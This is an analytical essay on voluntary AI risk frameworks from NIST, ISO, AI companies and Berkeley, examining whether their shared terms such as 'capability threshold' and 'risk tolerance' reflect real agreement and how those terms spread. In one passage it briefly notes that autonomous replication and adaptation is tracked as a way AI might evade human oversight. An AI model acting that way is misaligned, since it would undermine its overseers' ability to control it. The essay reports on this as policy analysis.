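# Shared Language and Hidden Disagreement in Voluntary AI Risk Frameworks

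## The frameworks and what it means for them to converge

A voluntary AI risk framework is a document about managing the risks of AI systems, and nobody was legally required to follow it when it appeared. Standards bodies, AI companies and university groups have all written such frameworks, mostly since 2023, and they use much the same terms: organisations have a risk tolerance, models cross thresholds, and safeguards keep severe harm unlikely. In places, this shared vocabulary may reflect agreement about how much danger is too much. It is weak evidence of agreement on its own, though, because two authors can use all these terms and still want opposite things done with the same model.

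### Four families of documents

The best known of these documents comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write it, but using it is optional. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its core is four functions: govern (set up policies and accountability), map (work out the context and the risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST divides each function into subcategories, worded as outcomes. Subcategory Map 1.5, for instance, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An organisation meets it by documenting whatever tolerance it chooses, since NIST does not prescribe one. NIST also does not certify organisations that use the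 framework.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. A profile is a document that applies a general framework to one kind of AI system or use. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the generative AI profile.

Version 1.0 of the main framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST could make those cuts without changing the language on risk tolerance. Under its numbering rules, a minor revision would become 1.1, and only a major one would change the first digit. NIST is also still working on profiles, and released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure on April 7, 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*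 web page. The agency now files its AI work under the heading "super intelligence", but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified in September 2026, still lists the framework by name.

The second family comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly in collaboration with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 31000 provides a general vocabulary of risk management for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. Both are guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements, and a company can pay an accredited body to certify that it meets them. According to Dhiman, the company sets up a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and a cycle of continual improvement, and works through an annex of thirty-eight controls. A certificate typically lasts three years, with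 annual audits in between. The auditors examine the organisation's processes, not the safety of a particular model. The standard doesn't define unacceptable risk, so the definition has to come from context, a contract or the law.

The third family consists of frontier safety policies, which AI companies write and publish to set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their own most capable models. Companies give these policies different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Magic's AGI Readiness Policy. A company following one usually tests a model for certain dangerous abilities, compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it has crossed one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by METR, a research organisation that evaluates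 AI models, lists twelve such policies. When METR compiled it, six companies that had promised a policy at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 had yet to publish one. The index gives revision dates for four of the twelve, so any claim that two companies agree needs a date.

The last family is academic profiles, which have no official standing and can be more specific than a standards body's documents. The main example comes from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework, subcategory by subcategory, for developers of large general-purpose models. It sets nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone using the profile. These include setting risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks and revisiting all the steps at each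 go/no-go decision about building or releasing a model. The current text is version 1.1, from January 2025, and updates are expected about once a year. In February 2026, several of its authors published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

A single company may well use documents from all four families at once. As early as October 2023, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, advised developers of the most capable models to start from NIST's framework and supplement it with other guidance, with the Berkeley profile as their leading example. They thought the framework needed supplementing because NIST publishes a catalogue of about 1,000 detailed controls for cybersecurity, but nothing similar existed for AI.

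### Tolerance, safeguards and three kinds of threshold

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept, ideally stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. A safeguard is any measure that lowers that likelihood or severity. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens and security that stops a thief from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work.

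People use "threshold" for three different things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes them by what each one measures and how it can be used.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if they were trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required reporting for models above 10<sup>26</sup>. Anyone with the training records can measure compute, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a very imperfect proxy for danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

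A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards. The ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon is a typical example. Evaluators can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, which is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely on capability thresholds for now. But the amount of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared.

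A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In theory this is the right kind of limit for AI too, since it concerns harm directly and makes different dangers comparable. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a company facing a hard numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

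They propose to connect the two by working backwards. The company first states how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would pass that limit, which informs the capability threshold.

The capability threshold depends heavily on the middle step. Suppose two companies both accept at most 0.001 additional mass-casualty attacks per year, or one in a thousand years. The first believes that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, so it can accept a model that raises each group's chance of success by one in ten thousand, because 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001. The second believes there are a hundred such groups, so it can accept a rise of only one in a hundred thousand. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two companies with the same risk threshold can set capability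 thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

The labels used in the documents are little help in telling the kinds of threshold apart. OpenAI called the thresholds in its 2023 policy "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do, without specifying the likelihood or severity of harm. NIST uses "risk tolerance" for what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold.

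### A test for agreement

Frameworks converge nominally when they come to use the same terms and structure, and substantively when they come to require the same decision given the same facts. One can test for substantive convergence by applying each framework to the facts about one model: what it can do, who will have access to it, what safeguards it has, and what is known about how well those safeguards work. The two frameworks agree in substance on that case if they require the same decision and disagree if they don't, regardless of how similar their wording is.

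Here are two invented policies, one sentence each:

> If a model crosses the capability threshold for severe harm, we will withhold it until we can show that its safeguards bring the risk within our risk tolerance.

> If a model crosses the capability threshold for severe harm, we will release it with safeguards unless we can show that the risk exceeds our risk tolerance.

Suppose that a model has crossed the threshold, that both companies have fitted it with the same filters, and that nobody can yet tell how well those filters would withstand a determined attacker. The first company has to withhold the model because it cannot show that the risk is within its tolerance, while the second has to release it because it cannot show that the risk exceeds its tolerance. The two policies use the same key terms in the same order, and the companies might even have the same tolerance, but they put the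 burden of proof on opposite sides. Because AI risk is so hard to estimate, the burden of proof will often determine whether a model is released.

Those two policies differ in response, meaning what the company must do once a model has crossed the line. Frameworks can also differ in definition. One company may use "severe harm" to mean a thousand deaths, and another may use it to mean ten. NIST and its academic interpreters provide a real but milder example. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Barrett and colleagues, writing under the same subcategory, Map 1.5, also want the limits to reflect "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to users, affected communities and society. A company with a reckless but carefully documented tolerance could satisfy Map 1.5 as NIST words it and still fall short of Barrett and colleagues'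 version.

Finally, frameworks can differ in where they set the threshold. This is easiest to see with compute, because the unit leaves little to interpret. A model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train is above the European threshold and was below the American one. The difference is easier to miss with capability thresholds. One company may set its threshold where a model speeds up a trained biologist and another where it can take a novice from start to finish, and both will call this the capability threshold for biological weapons. A shared glossary would clear up differences of definition, but not differences in where thresholds lie or what response they require. An analyst can compare where thresholds lie only in a common unit, and has to follow each rule through to the final decision to compare responses.

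The test is informative mainly for models near the thresholds, since nearly any two policies will approve a harmless one. It is also harder to apply to general standards such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which don't set a risk tolerance. Each adopter has to supply its own before the facts about a model can yield a decision. Two companies could therefore hold valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and reach opposite decisions about the same model without any auditor having made a mistake. In such cases, an analyst has to compare the standard together with each adopter's own limits. Dhiman makes a related complaint that crosswalks, the popular tables matching the clauses of one framework to those of another, make the frameworks look more or less interchangeable and so hide differences in their legal status, what they govern and how they treat risk.

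### Who relies on the words

When a legislature writes one of these frameworks into law without setting a risk tolerance of its own, it gives legal weight to the tolerance each company picks for itself. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true.

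Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline. A hospital that asks its vendor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate learns that the vendor has a process for managing AI risk. That is useful, but the certificate doesn't show how much risk would lead the vendor to stop selling the product.

A rival company may have the most to lose if frameworks only appear to agree. Barrett and colleagues hope that widespread norms will let developers stay competitive without cutting corners on safety, and this is a large part of the case for common frameworks. That depends on the frameworks agreeing in substance. A company might delay a model for three months because it believes its competitor has "the same threshold". If the competitor's threshold is higher or triggers only an internal review, the first company has lost three months and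 the more dangerous model may be on the market anyway.

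## How the shared vocabulary spread

The common terms reached today's frameworks mainly by two routes. One runs from ISO's general risk standards through NIST to the Berkeley profile. The other runs from a 2023 METR proposal through company policies to commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government was already mixing the two vocabularies in October 2023, and by 2025 a California law required large developers to account for both.

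Diffusion is the spread of a term or practice from one organisation to another through identifiable contact, copying or pressure. Similar wording doesn't establish it. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, explain why, using the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. They collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and noted which of 23 kinds of information each register had a field for. They measured the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields both had by the number at least one had. If governments copy whatever is current, registers adopted within two years of each other should be more similar than registers adopted further apart. Das and Guha shuffled the adoption dates at random to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. They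 found no significant convergence over time, although the registers shared a core of descriptive fields.

Governments that build a register can arrive at the same fields independently, because they face the same problems, hear the same advice and have few categories to choose from. Das and Guha would have treated even a positive result as only consistent with diffusion. To identify diffusion, they want evidence of a relationship between adopters: a borrowed template, technical help from one to another, membership in the same professional network, or officials' explanations of their design decisions.

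Evidence of borrowing is often easy to find in AI risk frameworks, because many authors name their sources. An acknowledgement or an attributed quotation shows borrowing. A shared author, or a government request that a company answered, shows contact, which makes borrowing likely but does not show what was borrowed. A shared word shows only a resemblance, and a weak one when the word is as ordinary as "severe".

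### From ISO to NIST to Berkeley

The borrowing from ISO is the best documented, because NIST attributed it sentence by sentence. For its 2023 framework, NIST took the definition of risk management ("coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk") word for word from ISO 31000. It adapted its passage on risk tolerance and took the term "residual risk", the risk that remains after treatment, from ISO Guide 73, ISO's glossary of risk terms. It also adapted its account of risk as a function of harm and likelihood from a US Office of Management and Budget circular, and its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD.

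NIST also promised to keep aligning the framework with international standards, and it began at once by publishing crosswalks. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) is dated January 26, 2023, when the ISO standard was still a final draft. On the same day, NIST issued a comparison of its framework with the OECD's AI recommendation, the proposed EU AI Act and two US government documents.

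NIST's list of crosswalks has since grown, and other organizations wrote many of them. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the software trade group BSA supplied one in April 2023. Japan's AI Safety Institute supplied two in 2024, one on terminology in April and one on concepts in September. Korean and Singaporean bodies followed in December 2024 and May 2025. In August 2025, INCITS, a US committee for information-technology standards, replaced NIST's original table for ISO/IEC 23894. NIST staff check that each submission describes NIST's framework accurately, but listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the other document.

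A crosswalk shows that someone found similarities between two existing texts, but not that either author borrowed from the other. The INCITS crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, which NIST hosts, states that the documents "were developed independently", with some shared foundations in an earlier ISO standard on AI terms. Their resemblance comes partly from that earlier standard.

Crosswalks can also make a term seem more widely used than it is. Microsoft supplied the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on NIST's site. It pairs subcategory Govern 1.3, on fitting risk management to an organisation's "risk tolerance", with clauses headed "General", "AI risk assessment" and "AI risk treatment". So Microsoft judged that the clauses cover similar topics, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 contains a matching rule about tolerance. A crosswalk can still help spread a term later, because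 a company that follows one document can use the table to describe its work in the other's terms.

The last step on this route is documented by Barrett and colleagues, who state that they adapted and built on both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894. There was also contact in the other direction, as NIST's list has included a taxonomy of trustworthiness from the same Berkeley centre since December 2023.

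### From METR to Seoul

One route ran from METR, then named ARC Evals, to Anthropic, although Anthropic published first. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19, 2023, and METR published its proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week later. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. METR gave a matching account, crediting Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

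METR set out five components for a responsible scaling policy: limits (which dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It supplied sample language for each and hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. It also warned early on that "Different parties might mean different things by 'responsible scaling.'"

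Anthropic also modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It mentioned policy proposals in the UK, EU and US, and noted that its measures for current models overlapped substantially with the voluntary commitments it and other companies had made to the White House that July.

The UK government then helped spread the vocabulary. Before its AI Safety Summit of November 2023, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and six did: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Alongside these, the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices companies could choose from, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Officials said they had gathered the practices from companies, academics and civil society. Anthropic's response on this practice, *Responsible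 Capability Scaling*, used the government's phrase as a heading and offered the company's September policy as an example. The idea had passed from a non-profit to Anthropic and then to the government, and it returned to Anthropic under a slightly different name.

In its statement for the summit, OpenAI listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the risks it would track. METR had introduced the phrase as its own label for a model's capacity to gather resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, and it noted that others called this "self-replication". The phrase is much better evidence of borrowing than "threshold" or "severe", because two organisations are unlikely to choose the same four-word label by chance. The UK government also used it in May 2024, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as an example of how AI might evade human oversight.

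OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023. It recognised other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked to METR's page, which proves that OpenAI knew of the proposal. But OpenAI didn't say that the proposal had inspired its own policy, and its layout was different, with four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical. OpenAI's text and Anthropic's both define catastrophe partly by economic damage in the "hundreds of billions of dollars". OpenAI may have taken the figure from Anthropic, or both may have chosen a convenient order of magnitude.

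Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework before the Seoul summit and called its limits "Critical Capability Levels". The company was one of the six that had answered the UK's request, so it had certainly been in contact with the UK government.

Safety frameworks had spread by imitation until the Seoul summit made publishing one a voluntary commitment. On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company chose them, how mitigations would keep risks within them, and what the company would do if those mitigations failed.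 In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Much of this follows the UK paper of seven months earlier, which had also proposed thresholds fixed in advance, mitigations tied to each one and preparations to pause. The UK government was behind both texts, so the first almost certainly influenced the second. One requirement was weaker in the later text. In 2023 British officials had recommended thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had met them. At Seoul, the companies accepted only that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached.

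A commitment of this kind is the strongest channel for spreading shared vocabulary, because it specifies in advance what signatories' documents must contain. The number of published policies is consistent with this. Three companies had detailed policies before Seoul. By March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one, and four more companies had signed up to the commitment. Some of the nine companies that published after Seoul might have written a policy anyway, but they would have had less reason to build it around thresholds and severe risks.

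The commitments were much less demanding about substance. A company could base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. A signatory that defined its thresholds by model capabilities and one that defined them by expected deaths would both have complied. The Seoul text was therefore well suited to producing convergence in vocabulary, whether or not it also produced convergence in substance.

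Zhipu.ai, one of the original sixteen signatories, is Chinese, so at least one Chinese developer accepted these terms. Its signature is not evidence that Chinese frameworks in general borrowed them.

### Compilers and templates

After Seoul, the vocabulary also spread through organisations that collected and compared policies. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described what Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies shared and linked it to the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had organised its policy around safety levels, OpenAI around risk levels and Google DeepMind around critical capability levels. METR used "capability thresholds" for all of them. This was a fair summary, but anyone drafting a new policy from it would have seen one term where the original policies used several.

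The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, did similar work. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published in February, calls thresholds an essential element of these frameworks. In June, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed the policies of its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum traced such policies to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023, and said that more than a dozen companies had published them after signing the Seoul commitments. It then proposed its own terms. "Enabling capability thresholds" mark abilities that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards, and "acceptable training or deployment thresholds" set how good the safeguards must be to proceed.

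These reports are strong evidence that the six companies were in contact, since all six belong to the Forum, which publishes on exactly this subject, but weak evidence of who influenced whom. The Forum was mostly describing policies its members had already written, so its reports would match those policies even if they influenced nobody. A change in a member's wording after a report would be better evidence, though still not decisive. For instance, OpenAI graded "risk" in 2023 and wrote of "capability thresholds" in its April 2025 version. By then it had signed the Seoul commitments, METR had published its compilation, and the Forum had issued its February brief. Any of these could explain the change, or OpenAI could have reconsidered its wording independently.

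A provision about competitors is more revealing than any single term. In 2023 METR suggested that a developer might let itself keep scaling if rivals were creating unacceptable risks anyway, provided it had pushed hard for regulation and openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. According to the Forum, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to reconsider its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but Anthropic would then keep more conservative safeguards than that developer and advocate regulatory action. OpenAI's 2025 policy similarly allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival had released a comparable system without comparable protections, but the company had to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

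These provisions match at several specific points, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared adjective would be. But every company that binds itself voluntarily has to worry about competitors that don't, and people working on that problem independently might well write similar exceptions. Anthropic's acknowledgement of ARC Evals makes borrowing the more likely explanation in its case. For OpenAI, borrowing is likely but undocumented.

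METR has since written a complete model policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for a hypothetical developer, with placeholders for a real one to fill in. METR based an early version on the third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers meet the requirements of the AI Act. The August 13, 2025 version draws primarily on the Code's safety and security chapter and secondarily on *Common Elements*. The November 18 version also draws on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and includes a key showing which passages come from the Code, SB 53 or neither.

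Companies' use of the model policy will be harder to trace. METR released it into the public domain, so anyone can copy it without credit, and an analyst may have only matching sentences as evidence. A company that copies it also shouldn't assume that METR recommends the result, since METR wrote in November that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

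### Where the routes meet

The UK paper of October 2023 is an early example of responsible scaling terms, such as thresholds and pauses, appearing alongside risk management terms. In it, British officials discussed residual risk and "risk acceptance criteria", which they called "standard in many other contexts". Their example of such a criterion was reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British health and safety law. At Seoul, the companies also promised to take international standards into account but did not name any.

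Researchers also helped to draft policy. Markus Anderljung, who wrote with Koessler and colleagues on the difference between risk and capability thresholds, is listed in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as vice-chair of one of the four working groups. He had argued in print for using both kinds of threshold before he helped to draft European guidance on the subject. His role is a documented route by which the research could have shaped the Code, but the group's drafts or minutes would be needed to show which sentences came from that research.

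SB 53 makes the most explicit link between company frameworks and outside standards. Under a clause that METR quotes in its model policy, a large developer's published framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". NIST's framework and ISO's standards are the obvious candidates for the first two, and the Forum's reports for the third. The clause requires only a description, so a developer could satisfy it without changing any threshold. But it gives every large developer a reason to mention NIST and ISO, so those names are likely to appear more often in company policies whether or not the substance of the policies changes.

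In Europe, the law's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can follow the Code or show compliance another way. The pressure here is legal, and a document that a company writes to satisfy a legal duty is no longer voluntary in the sense used so far.

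OpenAI's response shows that legal pressure needn't change a company's own vocabulary. It wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its legal obligations and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach. OpenAI notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Three terms in transit

The table gives the wording of eight documents in date order, including the earliest uses of the main terms along these two routes.

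| Date | Document | Limit on ability | How much risk is too much | Gravity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 | NIST's framework | none | the organisation's "risk tolerance" | "severe harms", "catastrophic risks" |
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic's version 1.0 | "capability thresholds" | for the next level of models, any "risk of catastrophe" found in testing | "catastrophic risks" |
| Oct 2023 | UK government's paper | "risk thresholds" linked to dangerous capabilities | more than the "level of acceptable risk" | "severe harm" |
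| Dec 2023 | OpenAI's beta | levels from "low" to "critical" | for deployment, above "medium" after mitigation | "catastrophic risk" |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | "thresholds", basis left open | "intolerable" | "severe risks" |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 | "Capability Thresholds" | above "acceptable levels" | "catastrophic harm" |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI's version 2 | "Capability Thresholds" | more than safeguards "sufficiently minimize" | "severe harm" |
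| June 2025 | Forum's report | "enabling capability thresholds" | above "acceptable levels" | "severe", "extreme" |

**Capability threshold.** In September 2023, Anthropic wrote of "a series of AI capability thresholds that represent increasing potential risks". METR's proposal, published the following week, used "limits" instead, so the wording may be Anthropic's, though the idea came from METR. By June 2024, Koessler and colleagues were calling capability thresholds an "increasingly popular" approach. That October, Anthropic (2024), which had used the thresholds to describe its safety levels, made them the formal trigger for stronger safeguards. A year after Koessler and colleagues wrote, the Forum found the exact phrase in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, while Amazon used "Critical Capability Thresholds" and Google kept its "Critical Capability Levels".

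The word "threshold" alone is a much looser link. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) finds that thresholds play a key role in the Seoul documents, the EU's rules, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, but adds that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. NIST's framework has no capability thresholds in Anthropic's sense, so an analyst who counted uses of the word would overstate how much the two routes have in common.

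NIST was the first to use "severe". In January 2023, it wrote that if an AI system is already causing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks, organisations should safely stop developing and using it until they can manage those risks. Eight months later, METR and Anthropic proposed pauses of their own. There is little evidence that NIST influenced them. Anthropic mentioned US policy proposals without naming NIST, and both organisations could have thought of pausing dangerous work independently.

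In the 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework, severe harm to many people was one of the things that could make a risk catastrophic. In the April 2025 version, "severe harm" is the main term. The change came after OpenAI promised at Seoul to publish a framework on severe risks. That promise is a plausible cause, but OpenAI could also have taken the phrase from its own beta.

"Intolerable" entered at Seoul and has spread less widely. Anthropic promised in its next version to keep risks below "acceptable levels", and the Forum used both "tolerable" and "acceptable". These terms have different meanings in the UK nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues cite. The threshold for unacceptable risk is a hundred times the threshold for broadly acceptable risk, and between the two the operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If AI companies used the words as British nuclear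 regulators do, a company that promised only to avoid intolerable risk could accept much more risk than one that promised to keep risk acceptable, but none of the documents in the table indicates that companies should use the words this way.

The term "risk tolerance" came from ISO Guide 73 into NIST's framework, where it refers to the organisation's own tolerance. The Forum's June 2025 report lists "Balancing Risk Tolerance with Potential Benefits" among its unfinished work, and says that the final decision on what level of frontier AI risk is acceptable requires public discourse and governance structures that represent collective values. There is a good case for that view, but it lets a developer use NIST's term without doing what NIST asks of an organisation that has no established guidelines to follow, which is to define a reasonable tolerance itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier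 Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded companies on whether they had defined their risk tolerances. Every company scored below 25 percent, and many of their thresholds relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

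## Why organisations adopt the same words

A company that promises to act at a "capability threshold" without giving a number may not know what the number should be, or it may have a fair idea and prefer not to publish it. The policy reads the same in both cases, so the documents seldom show why an organisation chose its words. Sociologists and lawyers have offered several explanations for why organisations adopt the same wording. The most useful difference between these explanations is in what they predict about the next version of each document.

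### Innocent explanations

Anyone deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon needs a word for the point at which to act and a word for the protections that follow. Aviation and nuclear regulators had a similar problem and settled on limits and safety measures independently of AI companies. Two organisations could easily do the same without reading each other's frameworks. The shared problem explains the frameworks' general structure (test the model, compare it with a limit, add protection) well, but it explains unusual phrases such as "autonomous replication and adaptation" less well.

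Common terms also save money. Dhiman describes companies that treat ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act as three separate jobs and end up with duplicate AI system inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports. A company that describes its risks in one set of terms can keep one set of records and show them to its auditor, customers and regulator. ISO lowers the cost further by giving ISO/IEC 42001 the same clause structure as its standards for information security and quality management, so a company certified under either already has much of what it needs. Common terms also help outsiders find the corresponding passages when they compare frontier safety policies, but their comparison will be wrong if they overlook differences in what those passages mean by "severe".

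Vague terms may also suit a young science. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. A company that committed to an exact limit in 2023 would have been guessing, and if it guessed wrong, it would later have had to follow a bad rule or break a public promise. A vague term lets the company make its meaning more precise as tests improve. This is a good reason for vagueness, but it weakens as the tests become more reliable.

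AI itself may be a minor cause. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate that by late 2024 language models had helped write up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases and roughly 14 percent in United Nations ones. It also cites research in which people who wrote with a model produced less varied content than people who wrote without one. Two policy teams that ask a chatbot to tidy their drafts could therefore end up with similar sentences without any contact. But the estimate doesn't cover risk frameworks, and the main terms were already in use by May 2024, so AI use is a better explanation for matching phrases in recent documents than for the core vocabulary.

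### Law, imitation and training

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), tried to explain why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as the people running them try to change them. They thought the pressure now came mainly from the state and the professions rather than from market competition. They described three processes: coercion, including legal pressure; imitation, which they linked to ambiguous goals and poorly understood technology; and shared norms, acquired through professional training.

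Legal pressure is the easiest of these to see in AI. A company hoping to use the defence in Colorado's original AI Act would have had no NIST certificate, so its natural evidence would have been internal documents arranged under NIST's headings. Its lawyers would have wanted those headings whether or not its engineers found them useful. The repeal in 2026 removed that incentive, but customers who ask for NIST or ISO paperwork still provide another.

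California's SB 53 works through disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a framework every year. The framework must document, among other things, the developer's "alignment with national/international standards". That summary overstates the duty, since the clause itself requires only a description. A developer could probably comply by saying that it had read NIST's framework and borrowed some of its terms.

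The penalties in California's SB 53 give companies a reason to be vague, because precise commitments carry slightly more legal risk. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own published framework. The Attorney General can check a promise to withhold any model scoring above 60 percent on a named test much more easily than a promise to manage severe risks appropriately. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, so a developer can't avoid the subject by redefining it, but the developer still chooses how precisely to describe what it will do about that risk.

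Companies also put pressure on governments. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, point out that powerful organisations try to build their own goals and procedures into society's rules. Their example is car makers, which try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. AI companies have had a similar opportunity. When a large developer cites the Frontier Model Forum to answer California's question about industry best practices, it may be complying partly with guidance it helped write.

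AI risk also meets DiMaggio and Powell's conditions for imitation, because companies disagree about the goal and cannot yet measure how close they are to it. Copying a respected competitor is a reasonable response and easy to defend, since a company whose policy resembles everyone else's is hard to single out for criticism. The copies needn't be exact. Beckert (2010) discusses researchers who hold that imitators always change what they copy, because they edit and translate it. Google's "Critical Capability Levels" could be a translation of this kind. Beckert finds the argument too defensive, because it still starts from pressure towards sameness and allows for difference only when organisations put what they copied into practice.

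Professional training may explain why a single company can use several vocabularies at once, with each team using the terms it learned. In Dhiman's account, security and compliance teams may take up ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of the information-security standard they already know, risk and engineering teams may adopt NIST's framework, and lawyers may work only on the AI Act. If training is the main way terms spread, a term should appear in a company's documents soon after the company hires people who used it elsewhere.

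In practice the three processes are hard to separate. Any of them could explain OpenAI's switch to "capability thresholds" in 2025. Schneiberg and Clemens complain that sociologists have put more effort into showing that organisations and their surroundings vary together than into finding out which mechanism is responsible. Research on AI frameworks could easily develop the same imbalance, because examples of similar wording are much easier to collect than evidence of motive.

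### Wording that everyone can accept

ISO writes its standards by consensus among national standards bodies. Its rules define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group of interested parties. A draft international standard then passes only if two-thirds of the votes cast by participating committee members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A clause that set the highest acceptable risk of death from an AI system would give every country with stricter or looser laws a reason to object, whereas almost nobody would object to a clause that tells organisations to assess their risks.

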